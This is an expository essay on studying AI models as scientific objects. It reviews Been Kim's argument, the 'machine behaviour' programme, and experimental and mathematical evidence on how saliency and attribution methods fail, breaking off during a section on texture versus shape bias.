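# Studying AI systems as scientific objects, alone and with people, as a basis for interpretability tools

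## The argument for studying AI models scientifically

Interpretability is the effort to make the workings of AI models understandable to people. Much of the work in the field goes into explanation methods, which take a model, usually along with one of its outputs, and return a proposed explanation. In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, proposed that researchers also study AI models as scientific objects, "in isolation and with humans". They would examine models by themselves and together with the people using them. Kim predicted that this research would supply principles for interpretability tools, but researchers might learn a great deal about models and still build no better tools.

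### Neural networks and explanation methods

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, the weights. It turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each species of bird that the photograph might show. The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the layer before it produced, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. In symbols, layer *l* computes

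a_l = f(W_l · a_(l−1) + b_l)

where a_(l−1) is the incoming list, W_l and b_l hold the layer's weights, and f is a function such as "replace every negative number by zero". The results, a_l, are the layer's activations. Once training is over the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ for every input.

An algorithm sets a network's weights during training. Starting from random values, it runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Anyone with the finished file can print every weight and, with enough arithmetic, work out what the network will compute, but they would learn next to nothing about why it produced that answer. In *Interpretability*, a set of slides for a machine learning summer school, Kim (2021) quotes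 and dismisses the opinion that a network is an "open book" because all its parameters are on record.

A language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A program generates text by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the passage and running the network again.

The most familiar explanation methods work on image classifiers. They produce an attribution, a number for each part of the input that is supposed to show how much that part mattered to the output. Drawn over the image, these numbers form a saliency map. The simplest method takes one of the network's output scores for a photograph, such as the score for "junco" (a small American bird), and computes its derivative with respect to each pixel. In her slides, Kim describes this as changing one pixel a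 little, seeing how much the prediction changes, and doing the same for all the pixels. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the junco score by 0.02, the pixel gets the value 2.

A user looking at the map wants to know why the network classified the bird as a junco, but the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to this one photograph. It does not show what would happen if the pixel took a quite different value. Other methods define importance differently, and some do not score pixels. They may measure, for example, how strongly a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes.

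### The premises and the conclusion

The fullest statement of the reasoning comes from Kim, in *Been Kim*, a short essay for the newsletter The Batch that looked ahead to 2023. Together with the abstract of the keynote it yields an argument of this form:

1. People who build explanation tools work by trial and error, and they start from intuition. Someone supposes, for instance, that users will find one weight per chunk of pixels easier to read than one weight per pixel, and builds a tool that returns chunks.
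2. Many of the tools have turned out to behave in ways that nobody expected.
3. Medicine also relies on trial and error, in the form of clinical trials, but pairs it with biology and genetics. Those sciences have many gaps, and they still provide principles for making drugs.
4. AI models are like the human body in the respect that matters here: they are so complex that people cannot read their behaviour off their design.
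5. Researchers can study models with the methods that they already use on people, and with mathematics as well.
6. Therefore interpretability needs a science of models alongside its engineering, and that science will supply principles for better tools.

Kim only implies the fourth premise, by repeatedly calling the models "complex aliens" and by using medicine as the comparison.

She supports the second premise with tests that interpretability methods failed. In one, saliency maps from an untrained network with random weights looked the same as maps from a trained one. She adds that explanations often change when a slight change to the input leaves the output the same, and that there is little causal connection between a model's output and the explanation of it. Even good explanations, she says, do not necessarily help people use a model better.

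These failures are serious, but they support more than one remedy. One possible reading is that developers published explanation methods before testing them properly, and that the field needs stricter tests. Some tests, such as comparing a trained network with a random one, require no theory of how networks work. A science of models could add an explanation of why a method failed and some guidance about what to build next, though the second premise alone does not establish that such guidance is available.

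The comparison with drugs has a similar limit. Doctors have often used a drug for decades before anyone could explain it. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. Trial and error alone can therefore produce a working tool. The history of medicine supports a more modest claim, that knowledge of the body improves the odds of finding the next drug. Kim asks for little more than this. She wants science and engineering to inform each other, and she points out that engineering also influences science, as when the success of convolutional networks (a type of network for images) in 2012 led to a series of theoretical papers on why they generalise so well.

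One difference between aspirin and an explanation strengthens her argument. Aspirin works on a patient who knows nothing about it, but an explanation works only through the person who reads it. So while biology has one kind of body to describe, a science for explanation tools has to describe both the model and the reader. This is why the keynote's abstract includes the words "with humans".

### Two overlapping spaces of concepts

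Kim wanted more from the science than better tools. In the abstract of her keynote, whose title includes the phrase "developing a language", she describes the ultimate goal as a language that would let people learn from AI. She explains the idea with a drawing of two overlapping circles, one for everything that people have a representation of and the other for everything that machines have a representation of. A representation here is whatever inside a person or a network stands for a thing and can guide what the person or network does about it. In *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Kim (2023) gave "this dog is fluffy" as an example of an idea in the human circle, and a move in the board game Go as an example from the part of the machine circle that lies outside human reach.

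In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a match. Its 37th move in one game puzzled the experts. Kim remembers a commentator of the highest professional rank falling silent and then calling it "a very strange move". The move turned the game in AlphaGo's favour, and Go players analysed it for years. On Kim's account, it belongs to a region of machine knowledge for which people do not yet have concepts. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she proposed a language to enlarge the overlap between what people and machines know. She said it should reflect the nature of the machines, as human languages reflect human nature, and expand what people know. In her view, it would probably resemble no human language, and people would need several such languages, since one for construction work would be of little use for writing.

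Move 37 is a good illustration of the picture but weak evidence for it. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations of the game. A surprising move could come from a concept that no human player has, or from familiar concepts and far more calculation than a human player can manage. To tell these apart, someone would have to find the concept inside the network and show that the choice of move depended on it. Kim did not claim to have done this. She warned her Stanford audience at the start of the lecture that they would still not know by the end how AlphaGo arrived at the move.

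The edge of the human circle is also blurred. When a student suggested that the machine translate its representations into human language, Kim replied that words are rough proxies even among people. Everyone in the room who heard "penguin" pictured a different one, and the differences multiply when a hundred such concepts are combined.

Her main concern in the lecture was the gap between what machines know and what people think machines know. She used "know" as shorthand for a network carrying and using information, which need not imply a mind. She pointed to three sources of the gap.

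- *Wrong assumptions about the machine.* People who see a few well-placed dots fill in the missing lines and perceive a shape. A researcher may take it for granted that a network does likewise, when its training has given it nothing like human experience.
- *Tools that do something other than what their users expect.* A user reads a score of zero on a pixel as proof that the pixel played no part in the prediction. For some popular methods that inference is invalid.
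- *Concepts beyond human vocabulary.* A tool that asks how far a network relies on stripes can find only concepts that somebody thought to ask about. Whatever lay behind move 37, if it was a concept at all, would escape such a tool.

The sources require different work. Experiments on models can correct a wrong assumption, and tests of a tool can correct a wrong expectation. When a concept has no name, someone has to find it and then teach it to a person. Neither step has an obvious counterpart in the study of drugs.

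### Four ways to study a model

In the lecture, Kim proposed that researchers treat models like a new species in the wild. The essay lists four methods for doing this. The first is observational study, in which a researcher watches a system from outside and looks for patterns, for example in groups of software agents that play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The second is controlled study, in which the researcher changes one thing and records what happens to the rest. The third, which she calls surgery, is examining a network's internals, as in work on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The fourth is theoretical analysis. Because a network "is made of math", researchers can sometimes prove what it, or a tool applied to it, can and cannot do, whereas biologists can seldom prove a theorem about an animal.

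Borrowed methods can bring old limitations with them. At Stanford, Kim mentioned the classic experiments on vision in which neuroscientists recorded from single neurons in a cat's brain. They had one cat and could reach only a few neurons at a time. She suspected that some interpretability researchers had adopted the habit of looking at one neuron at a time. They don't have that limitation, since they can read every activation in a network at once and change any of them.

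None of the four methods in the essay involves people as subjects, but the keynote draws on studies that do. The podcast page for TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022) lists the studies behind the keynote. They include two done on the network alone, a test of whether networks complete unfinished shapes and an analysis of how AlphaZero acquires chess knowledge, and one on how explanations from an unreliable advice system affect the people it advises.

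### The earlier proposal of "machine behaviour"

Three years before the keynote, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature*, had called for a science of intelligent machines. Its 23 authors came from computer science, economics, psychology, biology and several other fields. They wanted to study machines as "a class of actors", as researchers study animal behaviour, rather than only as products of engineering. Part of their argument was that the people who examined AI systems were mostly the people who had built them. Builders check whether a system performs its intended function, usually by its score on a benchmark, and they seldom have training in experimental method or in causal inference from observational data.

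To organise the field, they adapted four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had asked about animals. The first is about mechanism, meaning what triggers a behaviour and how the machine generates it. The second is about development, or how the machine acquired the behaviour, for instance through the choice of training data. The third is about function, or how the behaviour benefits someone and so stays in use. A successful trading strategy, for example, spreads because developers carry it from firm to firm. The fourth is about evolution, the history that still constrains present behaviour, such as early decisions about microprocessor design. Researchers can ask each question about a single machine, a collection of machines, or a hybrid system of machines and people. The authors judged hybrid systems to be among the hardest to study and among the most important.

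Both programmes adopt methods from the sciences of living things, insist on experiment, and include people in what they study. The *Nature* paper also states that studying mechanism would require continued work on interpretability, and Kim co-authored two of the three works it cites there.

Kim and Rahwan's group want the science for different purposes. Rahwan and colleagues wanted society to be able to foresee and control the effects of algorithms on news, credit, policing, dating and markets. Much of that work needs only inputs and outputs, which are often all that outsiders can get from a company's system. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan said that one hugely important aspect of machines "has nothing to do with how they're built". His co-author Nick Obradovich told Hao, in *AI researchers want to study AI the same way social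 scientists study humans*, that science has had methods for studying black boxes for centuries but has applied them mainly to living beings. Kim wants to look inside the models, because her science is meant to guide tools that explain what happens there.

The two proposals also study people at different scales. The hybrid level in *Machine behaviour* includes whole populations, with feedback between what algorithms show people and what people then do. Kim's studies with humans are smaller, typically involving one person, one model and an explanation. Findings at one scale may not hold at the other.

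The *Nature* paper also warns that machines may behave in ways qualitatively different from any animal, so researchers should avoid excessive anthropomorphism. Kim's description of machines as "aliens" is consistent with this warning. Her other favourite image, the machine as a colleague to converse with, is riskier because it encourages people to assume that machines are like them, which she identifies as a source of error.

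### The idea in wider use

Versions of the argument have since become common. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, observed that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by a large group of researchers who try to work out the computations inside networks, gives the field both scientific and engineering goals. Kim restated the two-circles picture in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), a position paper that starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts and proposes new words for the concepts each side lacks. By 2026 the comparison with biology had reached the general technology press. Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*,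 described researchers who observe language models, trace their internal signals and map regions by function, much as a biologist would with an unfamiliar creature. He cited Josh Batson of the AI company Anthropic for the view that models with hundreds of billions of parameters are in effect grown rather than built. Futurism quoted Batson calling the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. That description leaves less room for theory than Kim's list does. So many people now share the outlook that it hardly needs defending, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the outlook leads to better tools.

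### What would count as a principle

Kim's essay contains an example of a "principle", though she does not define the term. A team at the University of Tübingen found that neural networks for images respond more to texture, such as an elephant's skin, than to shape, such as its outline. If a saliency map of an elephant photograph highlights the animal's contour, a user who knows this result has reason to doubt the natural conclusion that the network recognised the shape, because the highlighted pixels also contain skin.

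The finding in this example concerns a class of models, whereas a quirk of one network would be of little use to a toolmaker. It came from experiments on the models, independently of any explanation tool, and a builder could work out its consequence for tools in advance. More generally, a principle is a general finding about models, or about people working with models, that lets a builder predict whether a given tool design will succeed or mislead. Finding that a particular method fails a particular test does not qualify by itself, since that is knowledge about the tool. A theory devised afterwards to explain a tool already built by trial and error does not qualify either.

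Kim uses the texture finding only to warn against one way of reading the map. The finding would be more useful if it changed what people build. For example, a toolmaker might vary texture and shape separately and report the effect of each. The keynote also included a finding about people that could guide design. AIhub reports that players of a cooking game still benefited from partly wrong advice when it came with a goal ("chop tomatoes for the pasta sauce"), but coped worse with errors when it came as a bare instruction. Designers could therefore attach a goal to each piece of advice, though this rule comes from one game and needs testing elsewhere.

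The strongest support for Kim's prediction would come from comparing a tool based on a finding with the best tool designed without it, on a task that somebody needs done. In her 2021 slides, Kim explains what "better" should mean in such a comparison. Interpretability requires knowing enough about a model for the purpose at hand, not understanding every part of it, and a tool succeeds when people are better off with it for that purpose. Kim writes that users liking an explanation "says nothing", and a tool that leads people to distrust a model is often more valuable than one that leads them to trust it.

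## How explanation methods fail when they are tested

Most of the failures behind Kim's argument concern attribution methods for image classifiers. Some of these methods produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. Others produce maps that change with what the network has learned, but people who read them still approve a faulty model. A mathematical proof also shows that the scores from one popular family of methods cannot settle questions that users routinely use them to answer.

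### How attribution works

If S(x) is the network's junco score for an image x, the pixel-by-pixel derivative described earlier, known as the plain gradient, has for pixel i the value

G_i(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

A gradient map fails when the score has levelled off. Suppose the junco score rises as someone brightens the bird's beak from black, but stops rising well before the beak reaches its brightness in the photograph. The slope at the photograph is then close to zero, so the gradient map leaves the beak blank, even though the network would not have recognised the junco without it.

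Integrated Gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by collecting slopes along a path. The user chooses a baseline image x̄, usually all black, to represent the absence of any feature. The method blends the baseline gradually into the photograph, averages the derivative over all the stages, and multiplies the average by the amount the pixel has changed:

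IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

The 2017 paper argues from axioms like this one because nobody has a set of correct maps to compare against. When a map looks odd, the cause may lie in the data, the network or the method, and axioms can at least rule out the method. After other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that Integrated Gradients was unique, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) listed sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. But a method can be the only one that satisfies certain axioms and still not help with a given question. The 2017 paper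 leaves open how features interact and what logic the network uses.

If the baseline is black, x_i − x̄_i is zero for every black pixel in the photograph, so the formula also gives those pixels a score of zero, however much the network relies on them.

SHAP, another widely used method, also has the completeness property. It scores each feature using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages the change in output when the feature is added to each possible group of the other features. SHAP replaces absent features with values from the training data.

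### The randomisation tests

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this modest requirement by destroying the learning in two ways.

For the weight-randomisation test, they took trained networks and replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down. The largest network was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals. For the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned no general relationship between images and labels. They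 give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change at any stage of weight randomisation. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, showed no change either. With shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the image. The maps from both guided methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no network.

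Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, gave mixed results. After several blocks of the network were randomized, the outline of a junco was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was similar. When the ranking included the scores' signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A linear model, S(x) = w · x, shows why the outline remains. Its gradient is w, and Integrated Gradients returns (x_i − x̄_i) · w_i, where x̄ is the baseline input. If w is noise, the gradient map is also noise, but the Integrated Gradients map is the photograph multiplied by noise, so the bird is still visible.

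Adebayo and colleagues also worked out how a random network can produce edges. Their example slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative for pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_(k,l), with k and l running from −1 to 1

where a is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform patch of the image all the neighbouring a's agree, so every pixel gets the same value. Along an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the derivative changes with it. The edges therefore appear in the map whether or not the filter has learned anything. They suggested only tentatively that deeper networks behave in the same way.

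Kim's summary that maps from untrained and trained networks looked the same is true for the two guided methods, partly true for Integrated Gradients, and false for the plain gradient and GradCAM. Later accounts also differ on which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as full passes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also passes SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, although its maps decay into something like rough edge detection and never into pure noise. These accounts could differ because the 2018 paper set no numerical threshold for passing, and its similarity measures sometimes disagreed with each other and with how similar the maps looked.

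### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had confounded the comparison between trained and random networks. A handwritten digit from MNIST is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network should highlight it, and a random network may also respond most strongly to it. The two maps would then agree even if the method had no fault. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object, which can cause the same problem.

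They therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to use a part of the image that a random one would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. On these tasks, the maps of trained and random networks differed clearly for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, and both methods highlighted the right object. The evidence consists of example maps for two methods, but the tasks were designed so that the correct answer was known, which is rare in this field.

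Alexander Binder and co-workers pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that randomising a network from the top leaves the activations in the layers below unchanged, and channels with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should therefore still partly resemble the original. They also showed that uninformative, noise-like maps score very well, because such maps bear little resemblance to one another. Ranking methods by how much their maps change can thus put a useless method first.

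Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on the network. But the objections rule out using the test to rank methods. Passing means little, and failing counts only where there is independent reason to expect different maps. There is such a reason for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the weight test on another classifier, VGG-16, and found that the maps from a group of methods that alter the backward pass barely depended on the upper layers. They cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that the maps from such methods converge to a fixed form as the calculation passes through many layers. This is compatible with the result on the custom tasks, where the trained and random networks differed in their lower layers as well.

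Researchers still run the test with these reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic. The result still depends on how the maps are compared. The paper reports that after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the old and new maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00, while a measure of their visual similarity fell to around 0.5.

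### Looking for a fault of a known kind

A method's output may depend on the network and still not help anyone find the network's faults. The 2020 debugging study therefore planted faults and tested whether 15 attribution methods could reveal them. Its main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

One fault was a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds and could sort empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy. The maps did reveal this. They matched a mask of the background with SSIM scores between 0.78 and 0.98, but that mask was weighted by the attribution the methods gave to the background alone. Against a plain mask,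 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.08.

The maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map of a mislabelled image looked much like the map of the same image from a network trained on the right label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). When they gave a picture of clothing to a network trained only on digits, the gradient map resembled the one from a network trained on clothing (similarity 0.70), although the correlation between the two maps' pixel rankings was only 0.001. Someone comparing the two maps by eye would not notice that one came from the wrong network.

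The researchers then recruited 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw photographs, the model's predictions and maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. In the same order, the medians were 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds, and 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on wrong labels.

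Participants were most decisive about the mislabelled model because they saw that its predicted breeds were wrong. The maps are nearly uninformative for that model. For the model with the background fault, most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected regions but did not firmly reject the model. The authors caution that people who know less about the subject than these participants knew about dogs might rely on the maps more.

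### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew where to look. An engineer checking an X-ray classifier may not know that it relies on a hospital's printed tag, and the images at hand may not contain the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three signals to the images of one class: a tag, stripes or a blurred background. They called a network "spurious" if adding the signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and "normal" if every such percentage was below 10%.

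Attribution maps highlighted the tag when it was present and known. On the hand X-rays, maps from spurious networks matched the tag's position with SSIM scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But maps also matched the tag's position when the network ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 for spurious networks and 0.76 for normal ones, so a highlighted tag doesn't show that the network relies on it. Every method failed on background blur by every measure.

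To imitate the engineer's position, the researchers compared the maps of a normal and a spurious network on images without the tag. They reasoned that if the maps are alike, nothing will alert the engineer, and they concluded that the methods fail to reveal an unknown signal. Their figures support this less clearly, because the similarity for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients was only 0.32 to 0.42. That is weak or slightly above weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. The study also lacks a baseline, such as a comparison between two normal networks trained from different random starts, whose maps would also differ somewhat. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds directly to the study, arguing that some explanations may be effective in this setting and proposing a score that is comparable across all types of explanation. Even if the maps carry the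 information, though, an engineer has only one network and no normal one to compare it with.

A second study tested whether people could still detect a model's reliance on spurious signals. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants which spurious signals to expect and told the others nothing. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The rest saw SmoothGrad maps, influence functions (which list the training images that most affected a prediction), or TCAV (which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names). The table gives participants' median willingness to recommend the model.

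| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, not warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV users who had been warned rejected the spurious model. The authors conclude that no method was effective for people without a warning. Explanations may still have had a small effect, since the median rating of the spurious model was one point lower among people who saw an explanation than in the control group. But a rating of 3 would not have kept the model out of a hospital.

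### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) identified a limit that a better colour scheme or longer user training would not remove, although either might improve such results. Kim co-wrote the paper.

The theorem concerns questions about a model f near one input x. Would a slightly higher credit score raise this applicant's chance of a loan? Does the output respond at all to the watermark on this X-ray? A user tries to decide between two possible local behaviours, such as rising and falling, by looking only at the scores of an attribution method. The result holds under these conditions:

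- The method is complete: its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear: if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way near x and continue outside that neighbourhood in straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.
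- The baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Call the user's chance of recognising one behaviour the sensitivity, and the chance of recognising the other the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model. Then for any rule that the user might apply to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

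An example with one feature shows how this happens. Let f(0) = 0, let f rise in a straight line to 2 at x = 0.8, and let it fall to 1 at x = 1 and go on falling at the same rate. The slopes are 2.5 and −5. With baseline 0 and input 1, Integrated Gradients returns

(1 − 0) · (0.8 · 2.5 + 0.2 · (−5)) = 2 − 1 = +1

A user who takes +1 to mean that increasing the feature increases the output will be wrong. The slope at 1 is −5, and increasing the feature from 1 to 1.1 halves the output.

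A second function stays at 0 until x = 0.8 and then rises with slope 5. It also reaches 1 at x = 1, so its score is also +1, but it is rising there. Nobody who sees only the score can tell which function produced it. Functions that behave identically near x = 1 can also get different scores. If the first function started at 3 instead of 0 and stayed the same from x = 0.8 onwards, its score would drop from +1 to −2.

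In one dimension, completeness alone forces this, because every complete method must return f(1) − f(0). Linearity extends the problem to many features, since the feature in question may act by itself. The plain gradient is not complete and doesn't depend on a baseline, and it correctly returns −5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always identifies sensitivity to small enough changes in a feature. It can be wrong for larger changes. For x = 0.2, it predicts an output of 5, but the true value is 0.5.

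The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success on every model in the class, so the methods might still work on networks that people actually train. The paper tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. It moved single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the effect on the network's output with what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method clearly beat guessing on images, though the features there were single pixels, and few users care about the effect of one pixel.

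The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers wrongly took Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on how well a treatment appeared to work.

Of all the results on attribution, this one comes closest to the kind of principle a toolmaker needs, because it covers even methods that nobody has invented yet. A complete and linear score will not answer local questions unless the designer can assume more about the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a related result about ranking features. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. No ranking can then be true to each model, stay the same across them and still put every pair of features in order. The proof takes four lines, and software has checked it.

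### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to state the question precisely and then evaluate the model until the answer is clear. To learn whether a feature matters near x, a user can draw random values for it from the neighbourhood, run the model on each, and see whether the output ever moves by more than some amount ε. If the feature has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If it has one, the chance of catching it after n runs is at least

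1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and L is a limit on how steep the model can be. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01 the bracket equals 0.6, and five runs give a chance of 92%.

The number of runs needed grows quickly if the model can be steeper or if the user wants to vary several features together. If the model can be a hundred times steeper, 90% takes about 575 runs. The number rises exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the calculated number is roughly 20,000 runs, and an image has far more than ten pixels. The user must also know L, and gets the answer to one question instead of a map that seems to answer many. That answer describes the model's behaviour but not the mechanism that produces it.

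### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation is another popular technique. Unlike attribution, which starts from a given photograph, it builds an image from scratch, adjusting it step by step until it activates one unit of the network as strongly as possible. If the result looks like a dog's snout, people conclude that the unit detects snouts.

Robert Geirhos, Kim and other co-workers tested this conclusion in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They built networks whose visualisations show arbitrary pictures, unrelated to what the units do on natural photographs. A developer could use this trick to hide what a model does. They also found that ordinary networks process the constructed images quite differently from natural ones. They proved that the technique is reliable only for very restricted kinds of function, which do not include neural networks in general. The difficulty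 resembles the one in the example above, because knowing where a function is highest reveals little about its shape elsewhere.

### From image classifiers to language models

Inception v3, VGG-16 and the other networks in these experiments date from the mid-2010s. The similarity scores and user ratings describe those networks and the software of the time, not present systems. The mathematical results still hold. Completeness follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, a random convolution produces edges, and the impossibility theorem covers any model class that meets its conditions. However, the theorem applies less directly to language models. It concerns local questions, which are about small changes to the input, while a user typically wants to know what would happen if a passage of the prompt were missing, which is a large change. Whether an explanation method can answer that question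 has to be tested by experiment.

Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, mostly by removing or masking parts of the prompt and measuring how much the output changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested a method that traces influence through the model's intermediate text as well as the prompt. The method beat simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, using two question sets and 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models.

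The value of such a win depends on how it is measured. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that attribution methods rank differently on removal tests depending on what replaces the removed part. *ICE* (2026) reports a similar dependence for language models and recommends altering the text in at least two ways and comparing against random scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that an existing measure treats methods unfairly when their average scores differ, because it then removes different amounts of text for each. Some measures are also circular. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers sometimes test whether the scores add up to the change in output, which is true of a complete method by definition.

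The old difficulty of predicting the direction of a feature's effect has also appeared in language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few recurring features. It compared each feature's attribution scores with the effect of pushing the model along that feature. In the main comparison, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction, the latter indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from the activations, had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

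*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that explanation methods run into trouble whether they use gradients or delete words. Gradients describe changes much smaller than the ones people have in mind, while deleting words gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training, so its reaction may reflect the strangeness of the input. The paper proposes including masked text in the training, so that masking words later is a fair test of what the model relies on.

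## Experiments on how models behave

Behavioural experiments test people's assumptions about networks directly. A researcher picks inputs that should produce different outputs depending on which assumption is true, runs the model and compares the results, much as a psychologist does with volunteers.

### Texture or shape

Ordinary photographs seldom show whether a network recognises an elephant by its outline or by its skin, since real elephants have both. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Kim draws on this Tübingen study in her example of a principle, where she warns about saliency maps that trace an elephant's contour. The team used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48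 texture images, such as a patch of elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They merged objects with textures by style transfer, which adjusts a picture step by step until it has the layout of one image and the surface patterns of another. One of the 1,280 results has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

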